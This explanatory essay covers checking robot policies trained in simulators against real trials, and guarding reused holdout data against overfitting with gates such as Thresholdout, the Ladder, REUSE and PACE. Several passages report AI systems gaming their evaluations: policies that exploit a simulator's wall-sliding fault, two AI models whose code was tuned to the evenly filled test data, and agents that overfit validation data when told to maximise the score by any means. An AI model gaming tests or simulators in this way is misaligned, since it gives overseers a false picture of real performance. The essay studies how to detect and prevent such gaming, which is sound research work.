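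In simulation, the researchers changed one setting at a time, such as friction or delay, and ran each policy 360 times per value. Policies from SPOTA and EPOpt, which both randomise the simulator, kept working over a wider range of values than policies trained in a single fixed simulator.

The difference was larger on the real machines, where each policy had 40 runs with the ball and 10 with the pole. The policies from the fixed simulator failed in all but two runs with the ball and in every run with the pole, although they had solved both tasks in simulation. The policies trained with randomisation mostly worked, without any training on real data.

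This is good evidence for randomisation but weaker evidence for the stopping rule, since EPOpt uses no such rule. The rule also requires a lot of training. Each round trains 21 policies, and with the settings in these tests, about four-fifths of the training data goes to reference policies that never run on the robot.

The bound can be misleadingly low if the training method gets stuck on the same poor policy every time, because the references will then be no better than the candidate. The bound also applies to the average over many simulators, so the loss on a robot with unusual friction could be much larger.

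### Timid policies

Wide ranges can make a policy too cautious for the conditions it will meet. Suppose the designer of the walking robot adds ice as a third, equally likely floor, on which long strides score −10 and short strides score 4. Long strides now average 0.7 and short strides 4.7, so the search picks short strides. If the real floor is grippy, the robot scores 5 when it could have scored 10.

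EPOpt, which trains on the worst 20% of runs, showed a similar trade-off in the balancing tests. Its policies performed somewhat worse under normal conditions but better in difficult ones, such as low friction.

The review by Muratore and colleagues describes two methods that can help. OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube by starting with narrow ranges of simulator settings and widening them one at a time, until the score dropped by more than a set amount. This makes learning easier, but the policy still has to handle the full ranges in the end. Other teams let the policy estimate the settings while it runs. A walking robot that could recognise its floor would take long strides on a grippy one and short strides on a slippery one. Across those two floors, it would average 7.5, compared with 6 for the best fixed stride.

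### Missing physics

Varying a simulator's settings cannot cover an effect that the simulator leaves out. All policies lost more performance when moved to the real cart and pole than when moved to the real ball and plate. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the cart's badly worn plastic gear caused the larger loss. They had varied the gear's radius in training, but the simulator did not model wear. SPOTA's bound assumes that the real machine resembles one of the simulators SPOTA could have drawn, and they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this.

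### Fitting the ranges to real data

Measurements from the robot can replace some of the designer's guesses about the ranges. A method by Chebotar and colleagues compares real runs with simulated ones, shifts the ranges towards settings that reproduce the real movements, and continues training. They used it to teach robots to swing a peg into a hole and to open a drawer. According to the review by Muratore and colleagues, policies trained with such updates usually perform better on the real robot than those trained with fixed ranges, but collecting data on it takes time.

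Most methods draw each setting independently, which can waste much of the information in the data. Suppose a robot pushes a box across the floor at a constant speed. The force required is proportional to the box's mass times the friction coefficient, so a 4 kg box with a coefficient of 0.5 and a 10 kg box with a coefficient of 0.2 fit the measurement equally well. If the program draws the mass from 4 to 10 kg and the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.5 independently, it will sometimes combine 10 kg with 0.5, which requires two and a half times the measured force. Newer methods avoid this by estimating which combinations fit the data.

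Randomisation can still help when a model is based on good measurements. In two studies covered by the review, policies trained on one carefully measured model worked on the robot, but policies trained on several models tolerated errors better.

Fitting a simulator to recorded movements can also hide physics that the simulator leaves out. If it doesn't model a worn gear, for example, the fitting program might raise the simulated friction until the recorded movements match, and the simulator could then be wrong about movements that nobody recorded. New trials of the finished policy on the robot may reveal such an error, but the old trials can't because the simulator already fits them.

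## Estimating real performance from many simulated and few real trials

The most direct way to check whether a simulator predicts reality is to run the same strategies in both. The Pearson correlation between the simulated and real scores is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, and near 0 if the simulated scores don't help predict the real ones. This invented example with four robot policies shows two problems that a high correlation can hide.

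| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| X | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Y | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Z | 80% | 100% | 70% |
| Average | 57.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| Correlation with real rates | | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Simulator A overstates every success rate by 20 percentage points but ranks the policies correctly, so a team can use it to choose a policy but not to tell a customer how often the robot will succeed. Simulator B's estimates are right on average but reverse the order of the top two policies, so a team that relied on it would release Y, which succeeds 10 points less often than the best policy.

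Some robotics papers therefore report a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) defines. Each policy is compared with every policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and its violation is the largest difference in real performance among those pairs. The measure is the average violation across all policies, which is 0 for simulator A and 5 points for simulator B.

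The correlation also depends on which policies the team compares. If the standard deviation is e for the simulator's errors and s for the real success rates, the correlation is roughly s/√(s² + e²). When e is 8 points, the correlation is 0.95 for a mixed group of policies with an s of 25 points, but only 0.53 for a group of finalists with an s of 5. A simulator can therefore correlate well with real results in a published comparison and still rank the last few candidates in a search poorly.

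### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested Habitat, a simulator that had just hosted a public contest for robots that drive to a given point. They scanned a laboratory room in 3D, with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements, and ran nine trained models over the same routes in the scan and the room. The 405 real runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total.

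With the contest's settings, nearly all the models reached almost every goal in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. For a second score, which also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.603, and the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

One cause was that a simulated robot in Habitat slid along a wall when it drove into one, instead of stopping, and the models learned to cut corners this way. The path score treated each slide as a straight line, even if that line passed through the wall, so some paths were measured as shorter than the shortest possible route. The real robot stopped as soon as its bumper touched something.

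Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best match came with sliding off and no random error. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. The lead in the simulated ranking of the model with the best real path score grew from 0.01 under the contest's settings to 0.06.

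These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine models and the same room. With only nine models, the correlation is also imprecise. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.875 would run from about 0.50 to 0.97. Real robots can't slide, though, which is reason to turn sliding off whatever the correlation.

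A simulator that works for one set-up may fail for another. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared networks that process camera images for robots. On four tasks, scores from a general simulated benchmark correlated at −0.475 with results on real robots, so networks that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. The correlation was 0.895 with simulations built to mirror the real experiments.

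### Correcting a simulated average

A team that is about to release a strategy also needs to know how well it will do. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a method called prediction-powered inference, which combines many cheap predictions with a few careful measurements. The team runs the strategy in N simulated situations. In n further situations it runs the strategy both in the simulator and for real. The estimate of real performance is

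(average of the N simulated scores) + (average of real score − simulated score over the n pairs)

The second term, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose a robot that loads dishes succeeds in 800 of 1,000 simulated runs, and the team also carries out 50 paired trials:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 31 | 2 |
| Real failure | 8 | 9 |

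In the paired trials, the robot succeeded 78% of the time in simulation and 66% in reality, so the rectifier is −12 points. The estimated real success rate is 80% − 12 points, or 68%.

The error bar comes mostly from the paired trials. The real-minus-simulated difference is −1 in eight trials, +1 in two and 0 in the other 40, which gives it a variance of 0.186. The variance of the 1,000 simulated results is 0.16. The standard error of the estimate is

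√(0.186/50 + 0.16/1,000) = 0.062

and the 95% error bar is ±12.2 points. The 50 real trials alone would give 66% ± 13.1 points, and 58 real trials would match the combined estimate. The thousand simulated runs have therefore saved the team eight real ones. Running a million more would hardly help, because the rectifier alone contributes ±11.9 points.

### When simulation saves nothing

Giving the simulated scores less weight can make better use of them. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated scores in both terms by a weight. With the best possible weight, the variance of the estimate is

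(σ²/n) · (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n))

Here σ² is the variance of the real outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes across situations for a single strategy. Kadian and colleagues measured the correlation across strategies, which is different because a simulator might rank ten robots perfectly without predicting which dishes any of them will drop. In the example, ρ is 0.54 and the best weight is 0.58, which narrows the error bar to ±11.2 points. The next table applies the formula to other correlations, again with 1,000 simulated runs, 50 pairs and a real success rate of 66%.

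| Correlation ρ | 95% error bar, in points | Real trials needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±13.1 | 50 |
| 0.3 | ±12.6 | 55 |
| 0.5 | ±11.5 | 66 |
| 0.7 | ±9.6 | 94 |
| 0.9 | ±6.3 | 219 |

Without the weight, a simulator whose outcomes correlate weakly with real ones makes the estimate worse. If real and simulated outcomes each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5.

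The weighted estimate can be worse than using the real trials alone, because the team has to estimate the weight from the same few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data and unlimited simulation, the weighted estimate is better only if ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.35 for ten. A team with very few real trials therefore has the least evidence that its simulator is good enough, even though it has the most to gain from simulation. The paper also reports that using the same pairs to set the weight and to compute the estimate tends to make the error bars too narrow.

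### Savings on real machines

Badithela and colleagues tested the unweighted method with a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and added more objects to the simulator from an online collection. Each test used 60 paired trials.

In the first test, a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate had to handle other objects. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.70, and adding 700 simulated objects reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. In the second, a general-purpose policy called π₀ put objects into a box. The correlation was 0.59, and the reduction was over 20%. These reductions are smaller than the variances alone would suggest, probably because Badithela and colleagues use error bars guaranteed to be valid for small samples.

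The third test left out the hardest of π₀'s starting positions. The policy's average real score rose to 0.98 out of 1, and the correlation fell to −0.05. The rectifier's variance was 0.029, twice the variance of the real scores, so simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed. Because the policy now did well almost every time, its real scores had little variation for a simulator to predict.

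A policy may succeed from one starting position and fail from another a centimetre away, so a single simulated run is a noisy match for the real run it is paired with. Badithela and colleagues simulated 20 slightly different starts for each real start and averaged the scores. They also used the same random seed for the simulated and real runs.

The method assumes that the extra simulated situations come from the same mix as the real ones. In the second test, π₀ averaged 0.82 in simulation on the photographed objects but 0.77 on the larger set. If the objects in the larger set are harder, the corrected estimate is about 0.05 too low for the objects the researchers meant to study. The rectifier can't fix this, because it measures only the difference between simulation and reality on the same objects.

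Luo and colleagues found that adding simulated trials greatly reduced the variance of a real-performance estimate in one test and barely reduced it in another. The first test estimated how close a self-driving car comes to other vehicles at intersections, using 138 real drives replayed in a detailed simulator and 781 further simulated drives. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9, and the variance fell by 82.9%. In the second test, a four-legged robot had to follow speed commands using a policy trained in simulation. The correlation over 200 pairs of real and simulated runs was only 0.07, and 400 more simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed raised the correlation to 0.62, but this used up 50 of the pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

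### Learned video simulators

Building a physics simulation of every kitchen is slow, so several teams now use learned simulators that generate video. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from a photograph of a real scene. The policy chooses an action, the video model generates the next camera images, and the policy responds to them. After 30 seconds, a language model that can interpret images scores the robot's progress from 0 to 5. The team compared the average scores with the leaderboard of RoboArena, a large set of tests on real robots. Running all eight policies took about 100 hours of processing on a high-end chip.

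*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) also compare their simulators with RoboArena results. *PrimeSim* (2026) instead uses a physics simulator as the reference, so its result shows only that one simulator can imitate another. The intervals in the table are rough and assume the policies are a random sample.

| Video simulator | Policies | Trials | Correlation | 95% interval | Reference |
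|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 4,186 simulated | 0.989 | 0.94 to 1.00 | Real robots |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 90 per policy | 0.983 | 0.85 to 1.00 | Real robots |
| *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* | 7 | 15 per policy | 0.61 | −0.27 to 0.93 | Real robots |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 | 300 per policy | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.00 | Physics simulator |
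| Rival model tested in *PrimeSim* | 8 | 300 per policy | 0.91 | 0.57 to 0.98 | Physics simulator |

Thousands of trials make each policy's score more precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six to eight points. The policies also differed widely in success rate. Those in *PrimeSim* ranged from 29% to 85% in the physics simulator, a range wide enough that even a mediocre simulator would get a high correlation.

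The rival model in the last row has the same fault as simulator B. The three best policies had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85% in the physics simulator. The rival model underestimated those rates by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points, respectively, so it scored the best policy at about 67%, slightly below the other two, despite a correlation of 0.91.

For each real run, the second and third simulators in the table took the first camera image and the policy's recorded actions, and predicted how the run would turn out. The policy did not respond to the generated video. This is an easier test, because the recorded actions already reflect how the real objects moved. It also can't replace real trials of a new policy, which has no recordings yet.

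When most real attempts fail, a simulator can have a small average error in its success rates and still miss most of the successes. The percentages in *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* imply that only nine of the 105 real attempts succeeded. The paper's simulator reproduced three of those nine and showed success in seven attempts that actually failed. Its policy success rates were still off by only 4.8 percentage points on average. A rival simulator that reproduced none of the nine was off by 7.6 points.

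Simulators commonly show successes that wouldn't happen on a real robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that an earlier video model often showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed, which inflated the scores of weak policies most. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two simulators using three policies, with five real and 11 simulated runs per task, and both made the tasks too easy. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 starting positions per task, and simulated scores were slightly high on three of four tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a Google simulator that instead underestimates success, though its correlation with real results across different kinds of unfamiliar conditions was 0.86 for the strongest policy. A team therefore can't assume a standard correction and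 has to measure its own simulator's bias.

A simulator can estimate a policy's success rate correctly and still be wrong about how the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested how well seven video simulators predict the ways policies fail and the small scene changes that turn success into failure, and found substantial gaps. An engineer who relied on such a simulator might fix a weakness the robot doesn't have.

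Jeon and colleagues also edited their starting photographs to show places such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. RoboArena's robots were not tested in such places, so the result shows only that the ranking barely changed in the edited scenes. Only real trials in those places could show whether the policies would rank the same way there.

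### Strategies optimised against the simulator

All these checks can fail when a search has tuned the strategy to the simulator. Suppose a simulator overstates the success rates of ten older policies by about 10 percentage points each. A new policy, found by search in that simulator, scores 98%, so the team expects a real rate of 88%. If the new policy relies on something like wall sliding, its real rate could be 40%, and the team could not have predicted this from the ten older policies. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that exploits its errors. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends deliberately searching for such exploits when testing a simulator.

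The Habitat results allow a rough test of this concern. Only three of the nine models had trained with sliding, so only those three could have learned the exploit. Under the contest's settings, their real path scores were on average 0.16 lower than their simulated ones, compared with 0.08 for the other six. A correction measured on the six would therefore have left the three overrated by 0.08. After Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off, the simulated scores were slightly too low for both groups, by 0.05 for the six and 0.04 for the three.

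Nine models are too few to rule out chance, especially since the differences within the first group ranged from −0.25 to +0.16. The three had also trained without random errors in their movements, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the extra error disappeared along with the fault they could exploit, as expected if sliding had caused it.

The paired trials therefore have to include the strategy that the team plans to release. Badithela and colleagues run all their pairs with the policy they are evaluating. If that policy exploits the simulator and succeeds in every simulated run, the estimate is 100% plus the average real score minus 100%, which is just the average real score. The estimate is still valid, but the simulation doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed.

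Twenty real trials would almost certainly reveal a large failure, such as a success rate of 40% instead of the expected 88%, but smaller differences take far more trials to detect. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that an error bar of ±10 points requires about 100 real trials, and *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. If the team then retrains the policy in the simulator, the search may find a new exploit, so the team needs new pairs of simulated and real trials to check how far the simulator can still be trusted.

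## Testing repeatedly on the same held-out data

A holdout gives a fair score only if it has not influenced the search. Suppose the shop keeps one month of till records as a holdout. A 30% discount earns more in that month than a 20% discount, so the programmer tries 35%, then moves the discount to half past four, and so on. Each step fits the rule more closely to the peculiarities of that month, even though the programmer never looks at the records. After fifty steps, the rule's score on the holdout is likely to be too high.

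Overfitting to held-out data by testing on it repeatedly is called adaptive overfitting. Correcting for the number of independent trials doesn't remove it, because each result shapes the candidates that follow. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the example of an internal benchmark on which a company tests improvements before deploying them.

### Random guesses that climb a leaderboard

Machine-learning competitions show how quickly a holdout can wear out. Contestants submit their answers to a set of questions, and a public leaderboard ranks them by their scores on some of those questions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a way to climb the leaderboard without any skill:

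1. Answer every yes-or-no question by flipping a coin. Do this 1,000 times and submit each set of answers.
2. Discard every set that scored below half.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the remaining sets gave.

In their experiment, 4,000 of the 12,000 questions counted towards the public score. The score of a random set then has a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points, and the 500 or so sets that scored above half are right 50.6% of the time on average. Each of them therefore contains a very faint hint about every scored answer, and the majority vote adds these hints together. Its expected score is about

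Φ(0.564 · √(k/n))

where k is the number of random sets, n is the number of scored questions and Φ is the normal distribution function. With k = 1,000 and n = 4,000, the score is 61%. On the other 8,000 questions, the same answers are right half the time.

The best single set of guesses out of 1,000 would be expected to score only 52.6%, so a referee who allowed for that luck would still be impressed by 61%. Rounding the published scores to the nearest 1.6 points would not stop the attack either.

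Developers acting in good faith can also overfit held-out data by combining many weak hints from it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records, 10,000 held-out records and 10,000 attributes, all random noise. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the outcome in both sets of records and combined 500 of them into one prediction rule. The rule was right 63% of the time on both the training data and the holdout, but only 50% of the time on fresh data. An agent that merges many small edits because each one slightly raised its held-out score could make the same mistake.

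### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program that stands between the developer and the holdout and reveals as little as possible. The developer can study the training data freely. For each candidate, the program, called Thresholdout, does the following:

1. It computes the candidate's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it reports the training score.
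3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout score with a small random error added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If a candidate scores 71% in training and 69% on the holdout, the developer sees 71% and learns only that the two scores are close. If the holdout score is 60%, the developer sees a number near 60%, and the warning uses one unit of the budget. The program also varies the threshold slightly at random, so that nobody can work out the exact holdout score by submitting many similar candidates. The idea of adding random errors comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that reveal little about any one person. Here the errors limit how much any one held-out record can affect the answers.

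In the experiment with random attributes, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, though the scores it reported could be off by up to 4 points, the threshold used. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good rule.

The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than most teams have. For 1,000 candidates, a budget of ten and a maximum error of 5 points with 95% confidence, it requires about 70 million held-out records. Dwork and colleagues ran their experiment with less cautious settings than the proof requires, and say that the proof's values are not meant for direct use. The budget can also run out quickly, because a search that badly overfits its training data, as many backtest searches do, will produce one candidate after another with a large gap between its training and held-out scores.

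### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own defence needs no training score. It follows a simple rule for updating a leaderboard:

1. Score each new candidate on the holdout.
2. If the score beats the best one published so far by more than a set margin, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

With a margin of 1 point and a published best of 70%, a contestant who scores 70.6% still sees 70%, and one who scores 71.8% sees 72%. The published score can improve only about 100 times, however many candidates people submit, which limits how much information the leaderboard reveals.

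The Ladder works against the coin flips because new records become rare. Of 1,000 random sets, only seven or eight are expected to beat every earlier one, so the attacker has a few hints to combine instead of 500. Blum and Hardt tested a version that requires a new candidate to beat the best one by at least one standard error of the difference between them. Its published score under attack was no higher than the expected best score from the same number of random guesses.

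They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition. The ranking hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the original leaderboard had shown little overfitting, so this test shows only that the Ladder does no harm when there is little overfitting to prevent.

The Ladder's largest possible error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1/3) as the holdout size n grows, so halving it takes eight times as much data. A randomised version by Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improves the rate to 1/n^0.4, so halving the error takes between five and six times as much data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. A company that runs twenty searches on one holdout, each with its own record, would face the same problem if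 the searches share results.

The Ladder keeps the published score accurate, but it is a weak test for deciding what to deploy. With a margin of one standard error, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent passes about 16% of the time.

### REUSE

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a stricter gate, called REUSE, for agents that repeatedly modify themselves. With a probability of at least 95%, or another level the user chooses, every promotion in the whole run is a real improvement. In each round:

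1. The search proposes K candidates. It can use separate development data and the results of earlier promotion decisions.
2. REUSE runs the incumbent and each candidate on the same n held-out tasks, which each of them passes or fails.
3. A sign test compares each candidate with the incumbent.
4. If any candidates pass the test, REUSE promotes the one with the largest gain. It tells the search which candidate won, or that none did, and nothing else.

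The sign test uses only the tasks that exactly one of the two systems passed. A task is a win if the candidate passed it and a loss if the incumbent did. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each of these tasks has at most a 50% chance of being a win. The p-value is therefore the chance of getting at least as many heads as there were wins when flipping a fair coin once per task. For 10 wins and 2 losses, it is 1.9%.

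A p-value of 1.9% would be convincing for a single planned comparison, but not after a hundred rounds on the same tasks. REUSE therefore gives each comparison only a small share of the total error budget:

δ = α / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1)]

- α is the acceptable chance of making any false promotion in the whole run, for example 0.05.
- t is the number of the current round.
- p is the number of promotions so far.
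- C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the t−1 earlier rounds ended in a promotion.
- K is the number of candidates per round.

#### Why the budget covers every history

The holdout can influence the search only through the promotion decisions, and the number of possible decisions is limited. If the search proposes one candidate per round, there are four possible histories before round 3: no promotion, a promotion in round 1 only, in round 2 only, or in both.

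Once the starting system, the development data and the search's random choices are fixed, each of the four possible histories determines one incumbent and one candidate. Someone with enough computing power could list all four pairs before opening the holdout. The actual comparison in round 3 must be one of those four, so it is enough to reserve part of the error budget for each. This turns adaptive overfitting into an ordinary problem of testing many fixed candidates.

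With K candidates per round, each past promotion could have gone to any of K candidates. There are then C(t−1, p) · K^p histories with p promotions, and each leads to K new comparisons, which explains the last two factors in the formula. The others divide the budget between rounds and between numbers of promotions. They use the fact that

1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) + … = 1

so the shares never add up to more than α, however long the search runs. Dwork and colleagues had already used a similar count of possible answers for a holdout that replies only yes or no.

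#### How much evidence a promotion needs

REUSE uses part of each share for the sign test and the rest to calculate a lower limit on the size of the gain. The sum of these limits is a guaranteed minimum for the total progress, which REUSE doesn't pass to the search.

Suppose α is 0.05 and half of each share goes to the sign test. In round 1, with one candidate, δ is 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so the p-value must be at most 0.00625. Seven wins without a loss have a p-value of 1/128, or 0.0078, which is too high. Eight wins have a p-value of 1/256, or 0.0039, and pass. The requirement then rises with every round and every promotion:

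| Round | Promotions so far | Wins needed without a loss, K = 1 | Wins needed without a loss, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 | 21 | 30 |
| 200 | 3 | 46 | 58 |

A team that generates eight candidates per round can still use the K = 1 column, as long as it picks one candidate on development data and tests only that one on the holdout.

Most real candidates lose some tasks as well. Sun and colleagues estimate the smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect as

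√(2d · ln(2/δ) / n)

where d is the share of tasks on which the candidate and the incumbent have different outcomes. If d is 10%, n is 2,000 and K is 8, the smallest detectable gain is about 2.7 percentage points in round 1 and 6.3 points in round 200 after three promotions. Late in a long search, REUSE will therefore reject most modest improvements. Sun and colleagues prove that some increase of this kind is unavoidable for a broad class of gates if the search may actively try to fool them.

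### A search with 75 false promotions

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. A language model proposed up to eight changes to the program per round for 200 rounds, and the team repeated the search with 30 random seeds. They checked each promotion on 50,000 examples that no gate used, and counted the promotion as false if the gain there was zero or less. The table shows the results with 2,000 held-out examples.

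| Gate | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final real gain, in points | Excess of the holdout gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of K: promote the largest positive gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Divide the 5% equally among 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

About 19% of plain best-of-K's promotions were false, yet its final program was as good as REUSE's. The false promotions evidently did little lasting damage, and the search had plenty of rounds to recover from them. With 10,000 held-out examples, both methods again finished equal, at 7.19 points, although best-of-K made 71 false promotions and REUSE made none.

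The guarantee therefore did not improve performance in this experiment. It would be more useful where each change is expensive or risky. If engineers had to repeat a safety review after every update to a robot, three reviews would be much better than thirteen, especially as two or three of the thirteen updates would bring no benefit. A team that needs an accurate figure for a customer would also benefit, because the reused holdout overstated the final gain much less under REUSE. However, REUSE's final gains were less consistent, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points across the 30 runs, compared with 0.4 for best-of-K.

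The experiment doesn't show that counting histories was necessary, because dividing the 5% equally among all 1,600 planned tests also led to no false promotions, even though it ignores adaptive overfitting. It is also unclear why REUSE made so much more progress than the equal division. With eight candidates tested per round and half the budget for the sign test, REUSE's threshold is stricter than the equal division's after its first promotion, and from round 7 even without one. An easier test can therefore explain only an early lead, and the rest of the difference may come from the two searches proposing different candidates. Thirty runs without a false promotion are too few to confirm the 5% limit, which rests on the proof.

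### What the guarantee assumes about live use

The proof requires a holdout that is independent of everything that shaped the search. A public benchmark may fail this condition if the training data of the language model that proposes the changes included the answers. A developer who rewrites the search's instructions in response to the held-out scores also breaks the guarantee, because the holdout has then influenced the search through something other than a promotion decision.

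The sign test also requires the tasks to be independent draws from a single population. Consecutive trading days are not independent, because one market crash affects many of them. A hundred customer requests written from the same template would also provide less evidence than a hundred independent requests.

Even if all these conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the population from which the holdout was drawn. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes two AI models that wrote faster code for distributing numbers among buckets. The test data filled the buckets evenly, and both models chose a method tuned to that pattern. Their speed-ups fell from 8.36-fold and 6.87-fold to 1.18-fold and 1.02-fold when a few buckets received most of the numbers. A fresh holdout with evenly spread data would have confirmed the large speed-ups, and REUSE could correctly have certified them. Similarly,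 if a simulator fault affects every held-out task, the holdout will confirm a gain that exists only in the simulator.

REUSE also certifies only average performance. A customer-service agent that does better on thirty routine requests and worse on five dangerous ones may count as an improvement. The team would need a separate test for the dangerous requests, with its own tasks and threshold.

### Betting on each candidate

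*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a simpler gate that can stop a test early. It also runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and ignores those on which they have the same outcome. The test then works like a series of bets, starting with $1 and staking half the current money on the candidate in each remaining task. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. PACE promotes the candidate as soon as the money reaches $20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

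If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the money doesn't grow on average. The chance of turning $1 into $20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter when the test stops. To be promoted, the candidate needs eight wins without a loss, or ten wins with one loss.

REUSE also requires those eight wins for a single candidate in round 1, but PACE requires no more than eight even in round 200. PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a search that tests 200 worthless candidates could make up to ten false promotions and still be consistent with the limit. The limit also assumes that the held-out tasks have not already shaped the candidate, and ZayxShawn presents experiments rather than a proof that reuse does no harm in practice. The 5% test in the last table was a version of PACE that always used the whole holdout.

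PACE's advantage is clearest when few real improvements are left to find. ZayxShawn tested small language models on school mathematics problems, while a separate language model proposed one change to their instructions per round. The holdout had only 40 problems, and the small models' answers varied randomly. A gate that accepted any higher score let through 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on 120 fresh problems. Under this gate, the smallest model ended 4.9 points worse than it started. PACE made fewer than one change per run, and all the models stayed near their original level. These averages cover only three runs per model, but they suggest why best-of-K did so well in the forest experiment, where the search kept finding real improvements that outweighed its mistakes.

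PACE's stricter acceptance rule can also reduce gains. In another test, removing a harmful instruction could raise the score by about 18 points. The gate that accepted any higher score gained all 18 on average, while PACE gained 14.

### When reuse does little harm

Heavily reused benchmarks have often remained informative in practice, despite the worst cases that the attacks and proofs describe. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two large studies from 2019. In one, researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks reused for years. Models were less accurate on the new images, but those that had improved on the old test sets had mostly improved on the new ones too. The other study compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

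One possible reason is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. Another, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that developers are using the Ladder without knowing it if they respond only when a new score is well above the old best.

Bertran and colleagues tested a third explanation, that successful strategies are simple. They had an AI agent improve models on eight data sets, including images, census records and text. After each attempt, the agent received a score from the same validation data. A second agent condensed each improved strategy into at most 32 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A new agent then tried to recreate the result using only this note and the training data. It came within 5% of the original performance, or exceeded it, in 38 of 41 cases. A note that short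 can't contain many peculiarities of the validation data, so most of the improvement must have come from generally good choices. Scores on a separate holdout also stayed close to the validation scores throughout.

They then replaced the numerical score with a single bit of feedback, which showed whether the agent had beaten its previous best. The final models were as good as before or slightly better on all eight data sets. This suggests that a search may lose little when the scores are withheld, which is encouraging for REUSE because it withholds them too. The limited feedback also allowed Bertran and colleagues to count the possible histories, as REUSE does. For up to 50 attempts and seven improvements, their 95% error bars for accuracy were between about 0.6 and 2.5 points.

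The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 stages, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. New agents working from short notes failed to reproduce any of those 38 results and 6 of the other 64. Asking a new agent to reproduce a winning result from short notes could be an easy way to check for overfitting. However, many of the agents that overfit had trained on the validation examples, and subtler overfitting might be harder to detect.

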